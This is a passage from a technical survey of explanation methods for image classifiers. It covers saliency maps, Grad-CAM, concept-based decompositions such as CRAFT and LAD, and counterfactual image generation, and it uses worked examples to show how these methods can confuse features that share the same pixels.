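For this photograph, the network was sensitive to the colour of the lesion, which no map of the lesion could have established. The evidence comes from one image and a network that was right only 64.6% of the time. A strong colour change can also produce a lesion unlike any in the training data, and the network's confident answer may then be poor evidence of how it classifies real lesions. In a further test, the researchers shifted and rotated the lesion and changed the patient's skin colour. The prediction changed a lot, and they raised the possibility of bias, but they made all the changes at once, so the test cannot show which one was responsible.

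In the LIMEcraft paper's user study, 20 participants rated the tool above LIME on every question. They most valued being able to choose regions and interact with the explanation, but they disagreed about whether the edits made a model's weaknesses easier to find. More experienced users were less enthusiastic about the edits. Users also have to think of the right edit themselves, and someone who never suspects the hairs will not remove them.

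### What a pixel's score means

Gradient maps avoid regions altogether. If a pixel's gradient is 3, making that pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.03.

A colour detector might average the red values over the wing, so every pixel in the wing affects its output. An edge detector subtracts one pixel's value from its neighbour's, so its gradient is negative at the first pixel and positive at the second. A texture detector combines many such differences across the wing. All three use the same pixel values, so they have gradients on the same pixels.

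In the four-pixel region from the discussion of LIME, the brightness classifier has gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the contrast classifier has −2.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. A standard gradient map shows only the absolute value of each gradient, so each classifier's map has four equal values. Software usually rescales a map so that its largest value is the brightest, which makes the two maps look identical.

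Keeping the signs would separate these two classifiers. For a linear classifier, the signed gradients are the weights, which describe it completely. But the gradients of a real network describe only how its output responds to tiny changes to one photograph, and recolouring a wing is a large change. If either red or stripes is enough for a network's classification, fading the red slightly may hardly change the output, even though the network uses red.

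Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with large changes by averaging the gradient along a path. The path starts from a baseline image b, often solid black, and ends at the photograph x. Pixel u receives the score

(x_u − b_u) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_u (b + a(x − b)) da

where a runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The scores of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images. For each of the five classifiers A to E, that total is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same as LIME's score with black fill.

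The scores of individual pixels within the wing can still differ. In the four-pixel example, they are the terms that LIME added up with black fill. All of them are positive for the brightness classifier, but some are negative for the contrast classifier. A pixel-level map can therefore give evidence that a region score lacks. If the high scores follow the wing's outline and leave its interior blank, shape becomes a more likely explanation than colour. But with a black baseline, every image on the path is a darker copy of the photograph, in which the red, the stripes and the outline fade together. The path never includes a brown striped wing, so the scores do not measure how the classifier would respond to one.

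The baseline also affects where the scores fall. In the hand-built network of Zhang and colleagues, the background was a very dark grey with the value 20 in each colour channel. Integrated gradients reached an F1 of 0.5 with that grey as the baseline, but not with black, the usual default.

Pixel-level methods work well when the evidence for two classes lies in different places. In an image of an ice-cream sundae, *What Pixels Are Enough?* selects pixels on the white scoop at the bottom of the glass for "ice cream" and pixels on the drizzle over the top for "chocolate sauce". The drizzle is brown, glossy and irregular in outline, and the selected pixels show all three features.

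Some researchers also score visual details by size, using wavelets, a mathematical tool that splits an image into fine and coarse patterns at each location. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) reports an animal photograph in which only the overall shape of a hind leg, at a scale of four to eight pixels, contributed to the prediction. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applies the idea to an elephant's trunk and ears, where the prediction depended on fine texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges. This helps separate features in the same place, since a wing's narrow stripes and broad outline would receive separate scores. But it cannot separate features of the same size, and a high score for coarse edges would not show whether the prediction depends on the wing being pointed or would be the same if it were rounded.

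### What Grad-CAM adds together

Grad-CAM starts from signals inside the network that may already distinguish between features. A late layer of a convolutional network, the type for which researchers designed Grad-CAM, has many channels. Each channel is a coarse grid of numbers, called activations, which are high where the channel detects a certain visual pattern. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes how Grad-CAM turns these grids into one map. It calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel, averages that gradient over all locations to get one weight per channel, and adds up the weighted channels:

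α_k = (1/HW) Σ_{u,v} ∂y/∂A_k(u,v)

map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

Here y is the class score, A_k is the grid of channel k, and H and W are the grid's height and width. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map shows only places that support the class.

Suppose that channel 1 responds to red and channel 2 to stripes, and that their activations at one location on the wing are 2 and 4. For a classifier with weights of 0.6 and 0.1, the map's value there is

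0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6

For a classifier with weights of 0.2 and 0.3, it is

0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6

Three-quarters of the first total comes from red, and three-quarters of the second comes from stripes. Grad-CAM computes both contributions before adding them, but the map shows only the sum.

If stripes cover the whole red area, channel 2's activation might be twice channel 1's at every location, and the two classifiers' maps would then match everywhere. If the stripes covered only half the wing, the maps would differ, and a viewer could tell which classifier depended more on the striped half. The features are therefore hardest to distinguish from the sum when they occupy exactly the same pixels.

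Summing the features' contributions can also hide a location completely. With weights of 0.6 and −0.4, red adds 1.2 and stripes subtract 1.6. ReLU turns the total of −0.4 into zero, so the location looks irrelevant even though both features affected the score.

Real channels rarely correspond neatly to features such as "red" or "stripes", so listing each channel's contribution would not be enough to explain a prediction. But keeping the channels separate is a promising starting point, and methods that draw a map for each concept build on it.

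### Big noses and pointy noses

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) gives a real example of two classifiers whose maps coincide. The face classifiers it studies predict 40 attributes, including "big nose" and "pointy nose". They share a network and differ only in the weights of the last layer, much like the two classifiers in the Grad-CAM example.

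The researchers drew maps of one face for both nose classifiers, using ordinary gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. All three methods highlighted the area around the nose for both classifiers, and the researchers could not tell from the maps that the classifiers used different features.

They then made counterfactual images with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a list of numbers, z, and reconstruct it from that list. They changed the list to

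z_λ = z − λ ∂f/∂z

which moves it in the direction that lowers the output of classifier f fastest. They increased λ step by step until the output had fallen by 0.6 or began to rise again, and then turned the new list back into a face. Because the autoencoder has learned to produce faces, the result should look like a plausible face with altered features.

Next, they gave the altered face to the other classifiers. They call this counterfactual alignment and measure it with the relative change, which is the change in another classifier's output divided by the change in the targeted classifier's output. A value near 1 means that both outputs fell by about the same amount, 0 means that the other classifier's output did not change, and −1 means that it rose as much as the targeted classifier's output fell.

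When the researchers lowered the "pointy nose" output, the average relative change in the "big nose" output was −0.86. When they lowered the "big nose" output, the average relative change in the "pointy nose" output was −0.42. So lowering the "pointy nose" output raised the "big nose" output, although the heatmaps for the two classifiers were nearly the same. The altered faces also showed how the nose changed.

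The heatmap comparison covers a single face, and Cohen and colleagues did not test whether those maps were faithful. The relative changes, averaged over many faces, are much stronger evidence that the two classifiers respond differently to changes in the nose. But they do not isolate one property of the nose. Lowering the "big nose" output also lowered the "bushy eyebrows" output, with a relative change of 0.82. The two classifiers may share some features, or the autoencoder may tend to change noses and eyebrows together.

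The researchers tested their method on a classifier with a known flaw, which they built by adding 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to that of a "smiling" classifier. On their example face, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 with the original smile classifier to 0.97 with the flawed one, and the eyebrows visibly changed in the counterfactual image. This shows the method can detect a feature the researchers know the classifier uses. A heatmap might also have caught this flaw, since eyebrows and mouths are in different places.

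The researchers also tried the method on classifiers that separate waterbirds from land birds. For a photograph of a mallard, the counterfactual image from one classifier had smaller nostrils and brighter colours on the head. A heatmap could have highlighted the head but not shown either change. The researchers suggest that the classifier may associate large nostrils with waterbirds, because many of the waterbirds in its training data are seabirds, some of which have enlarged glands at the base of the beak. That is plausible, but the colours changed too, so the image alone does not prove that the nostrils mattered.

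Counterfactual alignment can miss a feature that a classifier uses if the autoencoder cannot draw that feature. The names of the other classifiers can also mislead, since a "beach" classifier may respond to something else that often appears on beaches. Cohen and colleagues recommend having experts inspect the images and using several classifiers trained on different data.

### LIME and Grad-CAM in 2025 and 2026

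Few of the proposed improvements to LIME address co-located features in images. The 2025 survey by Knab and colleagues lists nearly 50 variants and sorts the problems they address into five groups: explanations that are not specific enough to the input, poor fit to the classifier, poor interpretability, instability, and slow computation. The survey has no group for several features sharing one score, and it does not list LIMEcraft.

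The survey includes a method that separates overlapping features in sound. A piano, drums and a voice may all play at the same moment in a recording, so silencing that moment would remove all three. AudioLIME first uses software to separate the instruments and voices, then switches each on and off individually. LIME's linear model can therefore assign separate scores to features that coincide, as long as the features themselves are switched on and off instead of the regions or moments that contain them. Doing this for photographs would require a way to remove a wing's red but keep its stripes, which ordinary image segmentation does not provide.

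Grad-CAM's successors mostly change how the channel weights are calculated. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues) chooses the weights that best distinguish an image from a group of reference images. A user can ask why a handwritten 9 is not a 0, and the map highlights the bottom of the digit. This is informative for handwritten digits because they differ mainly in where their strokes go. But DiffCAM still adds up the weighted channels at each location, so for the bird it would combine red and stripes just as Grad-CAM does.

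Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. They have no convolutional channels, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM to them has to decide which numbers to use instead. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang et al., 2026) examined 175 papers that had done this. Only 26 justified their version or explicitly based it on earlier work that had adapted Grad-CAM to transformers. A single standard transformer allows more than 100 plausible maps, depending on the choice of layer, internal numbers and weights. Some of the paper's maps for a photograph of a terrier concentrated on the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or were almost blank.

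These transformer versions still add up either the weighted numbers for each patch or the signals from the attention heads, which are parallel units that pass information between patches. Two transformer classifiers can therefore reach the same total at a patch for different reasons, just as two convolutional networks can. Unless a paper reports which version it used, readers also do not know which of the many possible maps they are looking at.

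## Splitting one map into a map for each concept

Grad-CAM calculates how much each channel contributes at every location and then adds the contributions together. Other methods split the network's activations into concepts, which are patterns inside the classifier that a person can name, and give each concept its own score and map. For the bird, a "red" map and a "stripes" map could both highlight the wing, and their scores would show which concept the classifier depended on more.

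In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a network that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap does not explain this mistake. Using their method, also called CRAFT, they found that the two most influential concepts were what they identified as "dirt" and "ski pants". Photographs of shovels often show dirt, or people in ski pants clearing snow, and the network had apparently responded to the astronaut's trousers as it would to ski pants.

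### How CRAFT finds concepts

CRAFT splits the network at a late layer. The first part, g, turns an image into a list of activations, and the second part, h, turns that list into class scores. The activations at the split must be zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU.

CRAFT first collects activations for small pieces of images. It takes images that the network assigns to one class, rightly or wrongly, cuts crops from them, enlarges the crops to full size and runs them through g. The activations form a matrix A, with a row for each crop and a column for each channel. An earlier method, ACE, cut out segments and filled in the area around them, which can distort the results much as it does in LIME. ACE also put each segment in a single cluster, so a red striped patch could not count as both "red" and "stripes".

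CRAFT then factorises A, which means that it looks for two smaller matrices whose product is as close to A as possible:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Each column of W is a concept, a fixed combination of channel activations. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Because no entry in U or W is negative, concepts can add to each other but never cancel out. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts per class.

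The Grad-CAM example has two channels, one for red and one for stripes. A plain red crop might have activations (2, 0), a black-and-white striped crop (0, 4), and the bird's wing (2, 4). Two concepts, (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for stripes, reproduce the activations of all three crops exactly. The wing contains 2 units of red and 4 units of stripes.

Next, CRAFT scores each concept's influence. It multiplies the amounts by random numbers M₁, M₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the output Y of h. A concept's score is its total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that would remain on average if all the other concepts stayed fixed:

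S_i = E[Var(Y | all M except M_i)] / Var(Y)

In the Grad-CAM example, the classifier with weights of 0.6 and 0.1 has the output 1.2M₁ + 0.4M₂ for the wing. The score for red is 1.2² / (1.2² + 0.4²) = 0.9, and the score for stripes is 0.1. For the classifier with weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the scores are reversed. Grad-CAM gave the wing the same value, 1.6, for both classifiers.

The last step is to draw a map for each concept. For a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative concept amounts that best reproduce the image's activations. It then applies an ordinary saliency method to the amount of one concept, as if that amount were a class score. Gradient methods require the derivative of the amount with respect to each pixel, but the amount is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no simple formula. Fel and colleagues compute this derivative with the implicit function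 theorem, which gives the derivatives of a solution from the conditions it has to satisfy.

Late layers tend to blend concepts because the network merges everything from the same class. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorise them again at an earlier layer. In a test, 73 people had to spot the one crop out of five that came from a different concept. With these finer concepts, non-experts' accuracy rose from 61% to 67%. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

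Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people predict a network's answers on new images. A score of 1 means people did as well as those without explanations. For huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53 and Grad-CAM 1.34. For leaves from a palaeobotany dataset, CRAFT scored 1.15 and the best saliency maps 1.13. For red foxes and kit foxes, CRAFT scored 0.87, and no method beat the baseline. The husky and wolf photographs come from the LIME paper, where snow in the background was the clue to the classifier's answer. The largest gain therefore came on a task where knowing the location alone already helps a lot.

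### Sending relevance through chosen channels

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, uses the network's own channels as concepts. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, in which each neuron j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of input i, and z_j is the sum of all contributions. CRP follows the same rule, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of every channel except the selected ones to zero. The relevance that reaches the pixels has therefore passed only through the selected channels, and its total measures how much they contributed to the prediction.

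The ordinary map for the Northern Flicker highlighted the head. CRP found separate "red spot" and "black eyes" channels there, and two "dots" channels on the body. The dotted texture contributed most. In the tail feathers, "red spot" was the second most relevant concept, so CRP can identify more than one concept in the same region.

CRP can also distinguish channels that respond to the same thing but play different roles. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that responded to buttons. The channels for round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard keys did the opposite. Maps of where these channels were active looked similar, but their relevance maps differed.

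In a study with 25 participants per method, people judged whether a black border around an image had influenced a network. With CRP, they recognised the border's influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time, compared with 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM. However, participants rated CRP the least clear method. The border occupies its own part of the image, so the study does not show how well people can separate colour from texture on the same object.

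CRP doesn't require factorisation, but it relies on each channel representing something recognisable. CRAFT can combine several channels into one concept, but it has to learn the combinations from image crops.

### Starting from names

CRAFT's concepts have no names, so a person has to look at the crops and decide what they have in common. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) start with the names instead in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*. Their method, language-anchored decomposition (LAD), uses a language model to write 25 short descriptions for each class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image, then scores each description at each location. LAD draws a small red circle at the location to direct CLIP to it.

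These scores form a matrix S, which replaces U in the factorisation. LAD keeps S fixed and learns only W, the combination of activations that goes with each name. For a new image, LAD calculates the amounts from the classifier's activations and the learned W, without using CLIP.

Akash and colleagues compared LAD with CRAFT and two other factorisation methods, ICE and FACE, on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34 network. The insertion score measures how well the top concepts restore the prediction, and the deletion score measures how much removing them damages it. Higher is better for both, unlike in the pixel deletion tests described earlier.

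| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

Letting the factorisation learn the amounts, instead of fixing them with CLIP, lowered the deletion score from 0.902 to 0.507. The descriptions therefore help LAD find combinations of activations that matter to the classifier. But the test does not check the names, because a wrong name attached to an important combination would score just as well.

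### Linking concepts in a graph

*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) builds the concepts into the classifier. Its model, G-CBM, factorises the activations of image patches as CRAFT does and turns each concept into a node in a graph. Each node gathers the activations of all the patches that contain its concept. A small network then passes information between all the nodes before predicting the class. It could learn, for example, that a dark area matters only when an irregular pattern is also present.

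They tested G-CBM on three sets of skin images, where it had to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles, and on ImageNet photographs of ambulances and recreational vehicles. The table compares it with a plain ResNet-50 by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Images | Plain ResNet-50 | G-CBM with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.891 | 0.923 |
| PH2 (skin) | 0.903 | 0.960 |
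| Derm7pt (skin) | 0.828 | 0.868 |
| ImageNet vehicles | 0.980 | 0.983 |

The advantage depends on the underlying network. With MobileNet-V2, G-CBM did worse than the plain network on all four datasets. PH2 has only 200 images, about 30 of them for testing, so the result on it is uncertain.

Removing G-CBM's concepts in order of importance damaged its predictions faster than removing them at random. The area under the deletion curve, which is lower when predictions degrade faster, was 0.767 on HAM10000 against 0.872 for random order, and 0.706 against 0.855 on the vehicles. This is good evidence that the importance scores reflect how G-CBM works. The scores do not explain an existing classifier, because G-CBM replaces the classifier's final stage.

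### Removing one concept at a time

If a method extracts colour and texture as separate concepts, removing each in turn from the activations can distinguish classifiers A to E, which LIME could not do. The removals produce the "colour only" and "texture only" outputs from the earlier table, and no two classifiers share the same pair of outputs. For example, C's output drops to 0.1 after either removal, while D's stays at 0.9.

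Sobol scores are less informative here. If c and t can take any value between 0 and 1, colour scores 1 and texture scores 0 for A, and the reverse for B. But both concepts score 0.57 for C, 0.60 for D and 0.50 for E, although C needs both features and D needs only one. The outputs after each removal are therefore worth reporting alongside the scores.

Fel and colleagues checked their ranking with such removals. The class score fell faster when they deleted concepts in order of their Sobol scores than when they followed an older, gradient-based ranking. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels most relevant to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The watermark had contributed to the prediction, but the network still recognised the safe with those channels off.

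These interventions may produce activations that no real image would produce. Editing the image itself avoids that problem but requires a generative model that can change one concept at a time.

### Concepts that mix colour and texture

Factorisation can separate red from stripes only if their proportions vary between crops. Suppose every crop of the bird shows them in the same ratio, with activations such as (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). A single concept, (1, 2), then reproduces all the crops exactly. One unit of it adds 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 to the first classifier's score and 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 to the second's, so the two classifiers again have the same map and score. CRAFT can have this problem because it factorises one class at a time, and the features that mark a class often appear together.

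Naming the concepts does not solve the problem either. If CLIP gives "red wing" and "striped wing" the same map in every image, LAD's factorisation determines only the sum of their two combinations of activations, and the data cannot determine how to divide that sum between the two concepts.

Some methods that use the word "concept" do not try to separate features in the same region. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) sort the patches of an image into clusters and measure how the output changes when they block each cluster. Their maps did better than earlier ones in deletion tests on ImageNet. But each patch belongs to one cluster and each cluster has one score, so the scores do not separate the effect of a wing's red color from that of its stripes.

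Researchers can also define a concept with example images. They find a direction in the activations, a concept activation vector, that separates images with the concept from images without it. If most of the red examples are also striped, the vector for red will partly represent stripes. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a score for one concept can include the effect of another without the user knowing. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) measures the overlap between two vectors with the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is near 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.

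Better examples can reduce the overlap. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses 2,916 generated images of single coloured shapes, with each of 36 combinations of colour and shape shown at every position on a grid, so colour does not predict shape. Photographs of birds or skin lesions rarely cover every combination of features.

### Names that do not match what the classifier uses

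A person who sees a row of red striped wings could reasonably name the concept "red", "stripes" or "wing". *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes several automatic naming methods that also rely on the images that activate a neuron most. Achtibat and colleagues show how much the name depends on the choice of images. The images that most activated the watermark channels suggested "white strokes", while the images in which those channels mattered most for a prediction suggested written characters. One of the channels also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so "watermark" would have been too narrow a name.

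One way to check a neuron's name is to generate images from it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores a name by how strongly the neuron responds to these images, compared with images generated from other names. *LINE* (2026) reverses the test by using a generative model to remove the named object from a photograph. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation almost to zero. This supports the names, but removing a volcano removes its shape, colour and texture together, so the neuron might respond to any of them.

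Naming a concept correctly does not show that the classifier uses it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer network on images without a microscope-lens artefact, then tested it on images in which they had added the artefact to a growing share of the melanomas. A linear probe, a simple model that predicts a concept from the network's activations, assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, although the network could not have learned to rely on it. This result partly reflected the correlation between the artefact and melanoma in the test images.

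ICON, their own method, considers the class and all the supplied concepts together and divides the variance of the activations among them. It attributed less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers to the artefact. When they trained networks on images where the artefact did accompany melanoma, its share in the final layer rose to as much as 43%.

### Concepts the method does not find

If a method fails to extract a concept, that concept gets no map or score, and a viewer may take the remaining concepts for a full explanation. Deletion tests can expose such gaps. LAD's deletion score was 0.418 on skin lesions, compared with 0.902 on ImageNet. Akash and colleagues found that concepts such as "irregular shape" mostly formed a ring around the lesion and missed the colours and pigment pattern inside it. Removing these concepts left much of the evidence intact, so the network's predictions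 changed little. CRAFT and FACE scored even lower on the lesions, at 0.366 and 0.254.

ICON gives a more direct warning by reporting the share of a layer's variance that the supplied concepts leave unexplained. A large share can mean that an important concept is missing, or that the network represents a supplied concept in a way that ICON's linear method cannot capture. The share does not identify the missing concept.

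LAD also worked poorly on vision transformers. On one such network, its concepts restored 98% of the prediction in the insertion test, but the deletion score was only 0.02. Akash and colleagues attribute this partly to a separate summary token that carries information about the whole image to the final prediction, because their deletion test leaves that token untouched. The maps were also poor. "Large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. Maps for colour were better, with "yellow peel" highlighting the banana.

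## How counterfactual images show what would have to change

Concept methods look inside the classifier for features that share a region of the image. Counterfactual methods change the photograph itself, as in the example of the red wing recoloured brown. Such pictures are hard to make because the edit has to change one feature without changing any others in the same pixels.

### The closest input with a different output

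Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain single decisions by a machine-learning system. In their definition, the explanation states that a score was p because certain variables had certain values, and that with other values for those variables, and all else constant, the score would have been p′. Many changes would usually do this, so they look for the smallest. For an input x, a classifier f and a target output y′, they search for the altered input x′ that solves

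min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the output misses the target y′, and d is the distance between the original input and the altered input x′. The search solves for x′, then increases λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout.

The result depends heavily on the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from an entrance exam score, an earlier grade average and race. They searched for changes that would give a slightly above-average student an average prediction. With squared differences as the distance, the search cut the student's grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. They then repeated the search for the same student and network using absolute differences, each divided by how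 much that variable typically varies among students. This time the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell from 39 to 34. They prefer absolute differences because these tend to change only a few variables, which makes the answers easier for people to understand.

They also warn that a variable may matter even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Each counterfactual shows one way to change the decision, and there may be others.

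### Single-feature edits of the five classifiers

We can tell classifiers A to E apart by removing colour and texture one at a time, from either the activations or the photograph. The last column of the table adds the closest counterfactual, assuming that each feature can fade gradually from 1 to 0, the distance is the total amount of fading, and the class changes when the output falls to 0.5.

| Classifier | Colour removed | Texture removed | Smallest change that lowers the output to 0.5 |
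|---|---|---|---|
| A (colour alone) | 0.1 | 0.9 | Fade the colour by half |
| B (texture alone) | 0.9 | 0.1 | Fade the texture by half |
| C (needs both) | 0.1 | 0.1 | Fade either one by half |
| D (either will do) | 0.9 | 0.9 | Fade both by half |
| E (half the credit each) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Any fading that adds up to one whole feature |

The closest counterfactual is less informative than the two removals. For C, the search might return a picture with faded colour, which is also the closest counterfactual for A, so a viewer could wrongly conclude that C does not use texture. A picture with both features half faded is a closest counterfactual for both D and E. With squared distances, the closest counterfactual for C would instead fade both features by about 29%.

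Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help with C. For D, the useful evidence comes from edits that leave the class unchanged and so don't produce counterfactual images. D still outputs 0.9 when either feature is removed alone, which shows that each feature is enough without the other. Someone who wants to know which features a classifier uses should therefore record the output after every edit, including those that don't change the class.

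### Swapping regions changes every feature in them

The law school network takes named variables, so changing one variable changes one property of the student. A photograph's variables are its pixels, and an edit that changes few pixels does not necessarily change few features. Pasting in a small patch from another bird may change the colour, texture and outline there at once, while recolouring the bird's wing alters every pixel in the wing but only one feature.

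Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, paste in patches. They take the photograph to be explained, I, and a second photograph, I′, that the network assigns to another class. A late layer of the network represents each photograph as a grid of cells, and they look for the fewest cells to copy from I′ into I before the prediction changes:

g(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ g(I) + a ∘ P g(I′)

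Here g is the part of the network up to that layer, a is a list of ones and zeros that marks the cells to replace, ∘ multiplies cell by cell, and P rearranges the cells of I′ so that any of them can go in any position. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method makes the best single swap, then the next best, and so on until the predicted class changes.

For a bird classifier with a 7 by 7 grid, the prediction changed after an average of 7.4 swaps when the other species was chosen at random, and after 5.3 when it was a similar species. The classifier mistook one red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird, apparently because the red spot on its wing was hardly visible. The method copied in a patch with a red spot from another blackbird to move the prediction towards the right species.

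But each cell holds 512 channels, and a swap replaces all of them. Swapping in a red spot also brings in its shape, its edges and the texture of the feathers around it. Goyal and colleagues also tested the method on drawings of a single circle, square or triangle in one of three colours, using a network that classified the drawings by shape. The method located the right cells every time. Yet swapping a red circle for a blue square changes both colour and shape, so the explanation would fit a network that classifies by colour just as well. The researchers know that this network uses shape because colour did not predict the labels.

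*Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) describes CLEAR Image, a method that replaces parts of an image with parts of a generated one. A generative model makes a healthy version of a chest X-ray that shows pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs). CLEAR Image divides both versions into matching segments and swaps healthy segments into the original, up to four at a time. It records the classifier's output for each combination and fits a logistic regression to the results.

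Counterfactual images also show how regions combine, which LIME's scores leave out. In one X-ray, the probability of effusion was about 1 and stayed there when CLEAR Image replaced either segment 4 or segment 11. Replacing both lowered it to 0.43. So either segment was enough to sustain the diagnosis, just as either feature is enough for classifier D. Replacing a single segment changed the class of only 17% of the X-rays. Another 30% needed two segments replaced, 24% needed three and 24% needed four. In the remaining 5%, replacing up to four segments did not change the class.

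A healthy segment can differ from the diseased one in cloudiness, lung outline and fine texture, and the swap changes all of these. The swap would isolate one feature only if the generated X-ray differed from the original in that feature alone. The generative model therefore limits what White and colleagues' explanations can show within a segment.

### Why changing pixels directly produces noise

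Another option is to apply the counterfactual objective directly to the pixels instead of regions and search for any small change that alters the classification. With deep networks, this change is usually invisible.

Some arithmetic shows why. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Suppose that each value runs from 0 to 1 and that the score of another class has an average gradient of 0.01 per value, ignoring signs. Changing every value by 0.004, about one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file, in whichever direction raises that score, would raise it by about

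196,608 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 7.9

A change too small for a viewer to see could easily be enough to change the prediction. Penalizing the altered photograph's distance from the original does little to prevent this, because the two are already very close.

Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues recognised that it is "a counterfactual by a different name", since both come from the smallest change that alters the classification. They suggested that adversarial examples lie slightly outside the space of real images. They argued that a counterfactual should describe a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as closeness to the original. They did not think counterfactuals could yet be used reliably on photographs.

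An adversarial example is accurate as an explanation, because the network does respond to its pattern of tiny changes. But a person couldn't name that pattern as a feature, and it doesn't show whether the network would still recognise a brown or plain wing.

Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, write the missing requirement into the objective:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ and q(x′) ≥ ε

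Here f gives the predicted class, y′ is the target class, q(x′) is how likely the altered image is among real images of that class, and ε is the minimum likelihood allowed. No one can calculate q for photographs, so in practice a generative model takes its place. The model is trained on many real images and mostly produces images that resemble them.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes the simplest way to search for a counterfactual with a generative model. Researchers made the counterfactual faces for the nose classifiers in much the same way. The search changes the photograph's latent code instead of its pixels. This code is the short list of numbers that represents the photograph in the generative model. A small change to it alters many pixels together, for example by darkening a whole wing, so the search cannot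 adjust each pixel independently.

This makes noise less likely but does not rule it out. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) notes that an ordinary search through latent codes can still produce unrealistic images. A realistic image can also be an attack rather than an explanation. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that some attack methods use generative models too.

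*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* compares pixel edits with latent edits on 100 photographs of zebras and sorrels, which are reddish-brown horses. Pixel edits changed the classifier's prediction for 99% of the photographs, and latent edits changed it for all of them. However, the pixel edits left artefacts with no clear meaning, while the latent edits made more meaningful changes.

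The same test shows that a common measure of realism can be misleading. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of altered images with real ones, and lower is better. Pixel edits restricted by a mask had an FID of 26.8, while the paper's own masked latent edits had 48.6. An edit that barely changes a photograph will score well even if viewers can't make sense of the change.

### How GANterfactual works

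Mertes and colleagues designed GANterfactual for classifiers that rely on texture, such as the clouding of the lungs in pneumonia. They treat generating a counterfactual image as translation between two sets of images. The translator should turn an X-ray showing pneumonia into one showing healthy lungs, or the reverse, and keep everything that does not distinguish the two classes.

The counterfactual method starts from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks train against each other. A generator makes images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to make more realistic images.

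Translators of this kind often learn from matched pairs, but hardly anyone has pairs of X-rays that differ only in whether the patient has pneumonia. CycleGAN, an existing method, avoids the need for pairs by training two GANs together. Let X be the healthy X-rays and Y those with pneumonia. Generator G translates from X to Y, and generator F translates from Y to X. Discriminator D_Y judges whether an image looks like a real member of Y, and D_X does the same for X. The loss for G and D_Y is

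L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E_y[log D_Y(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

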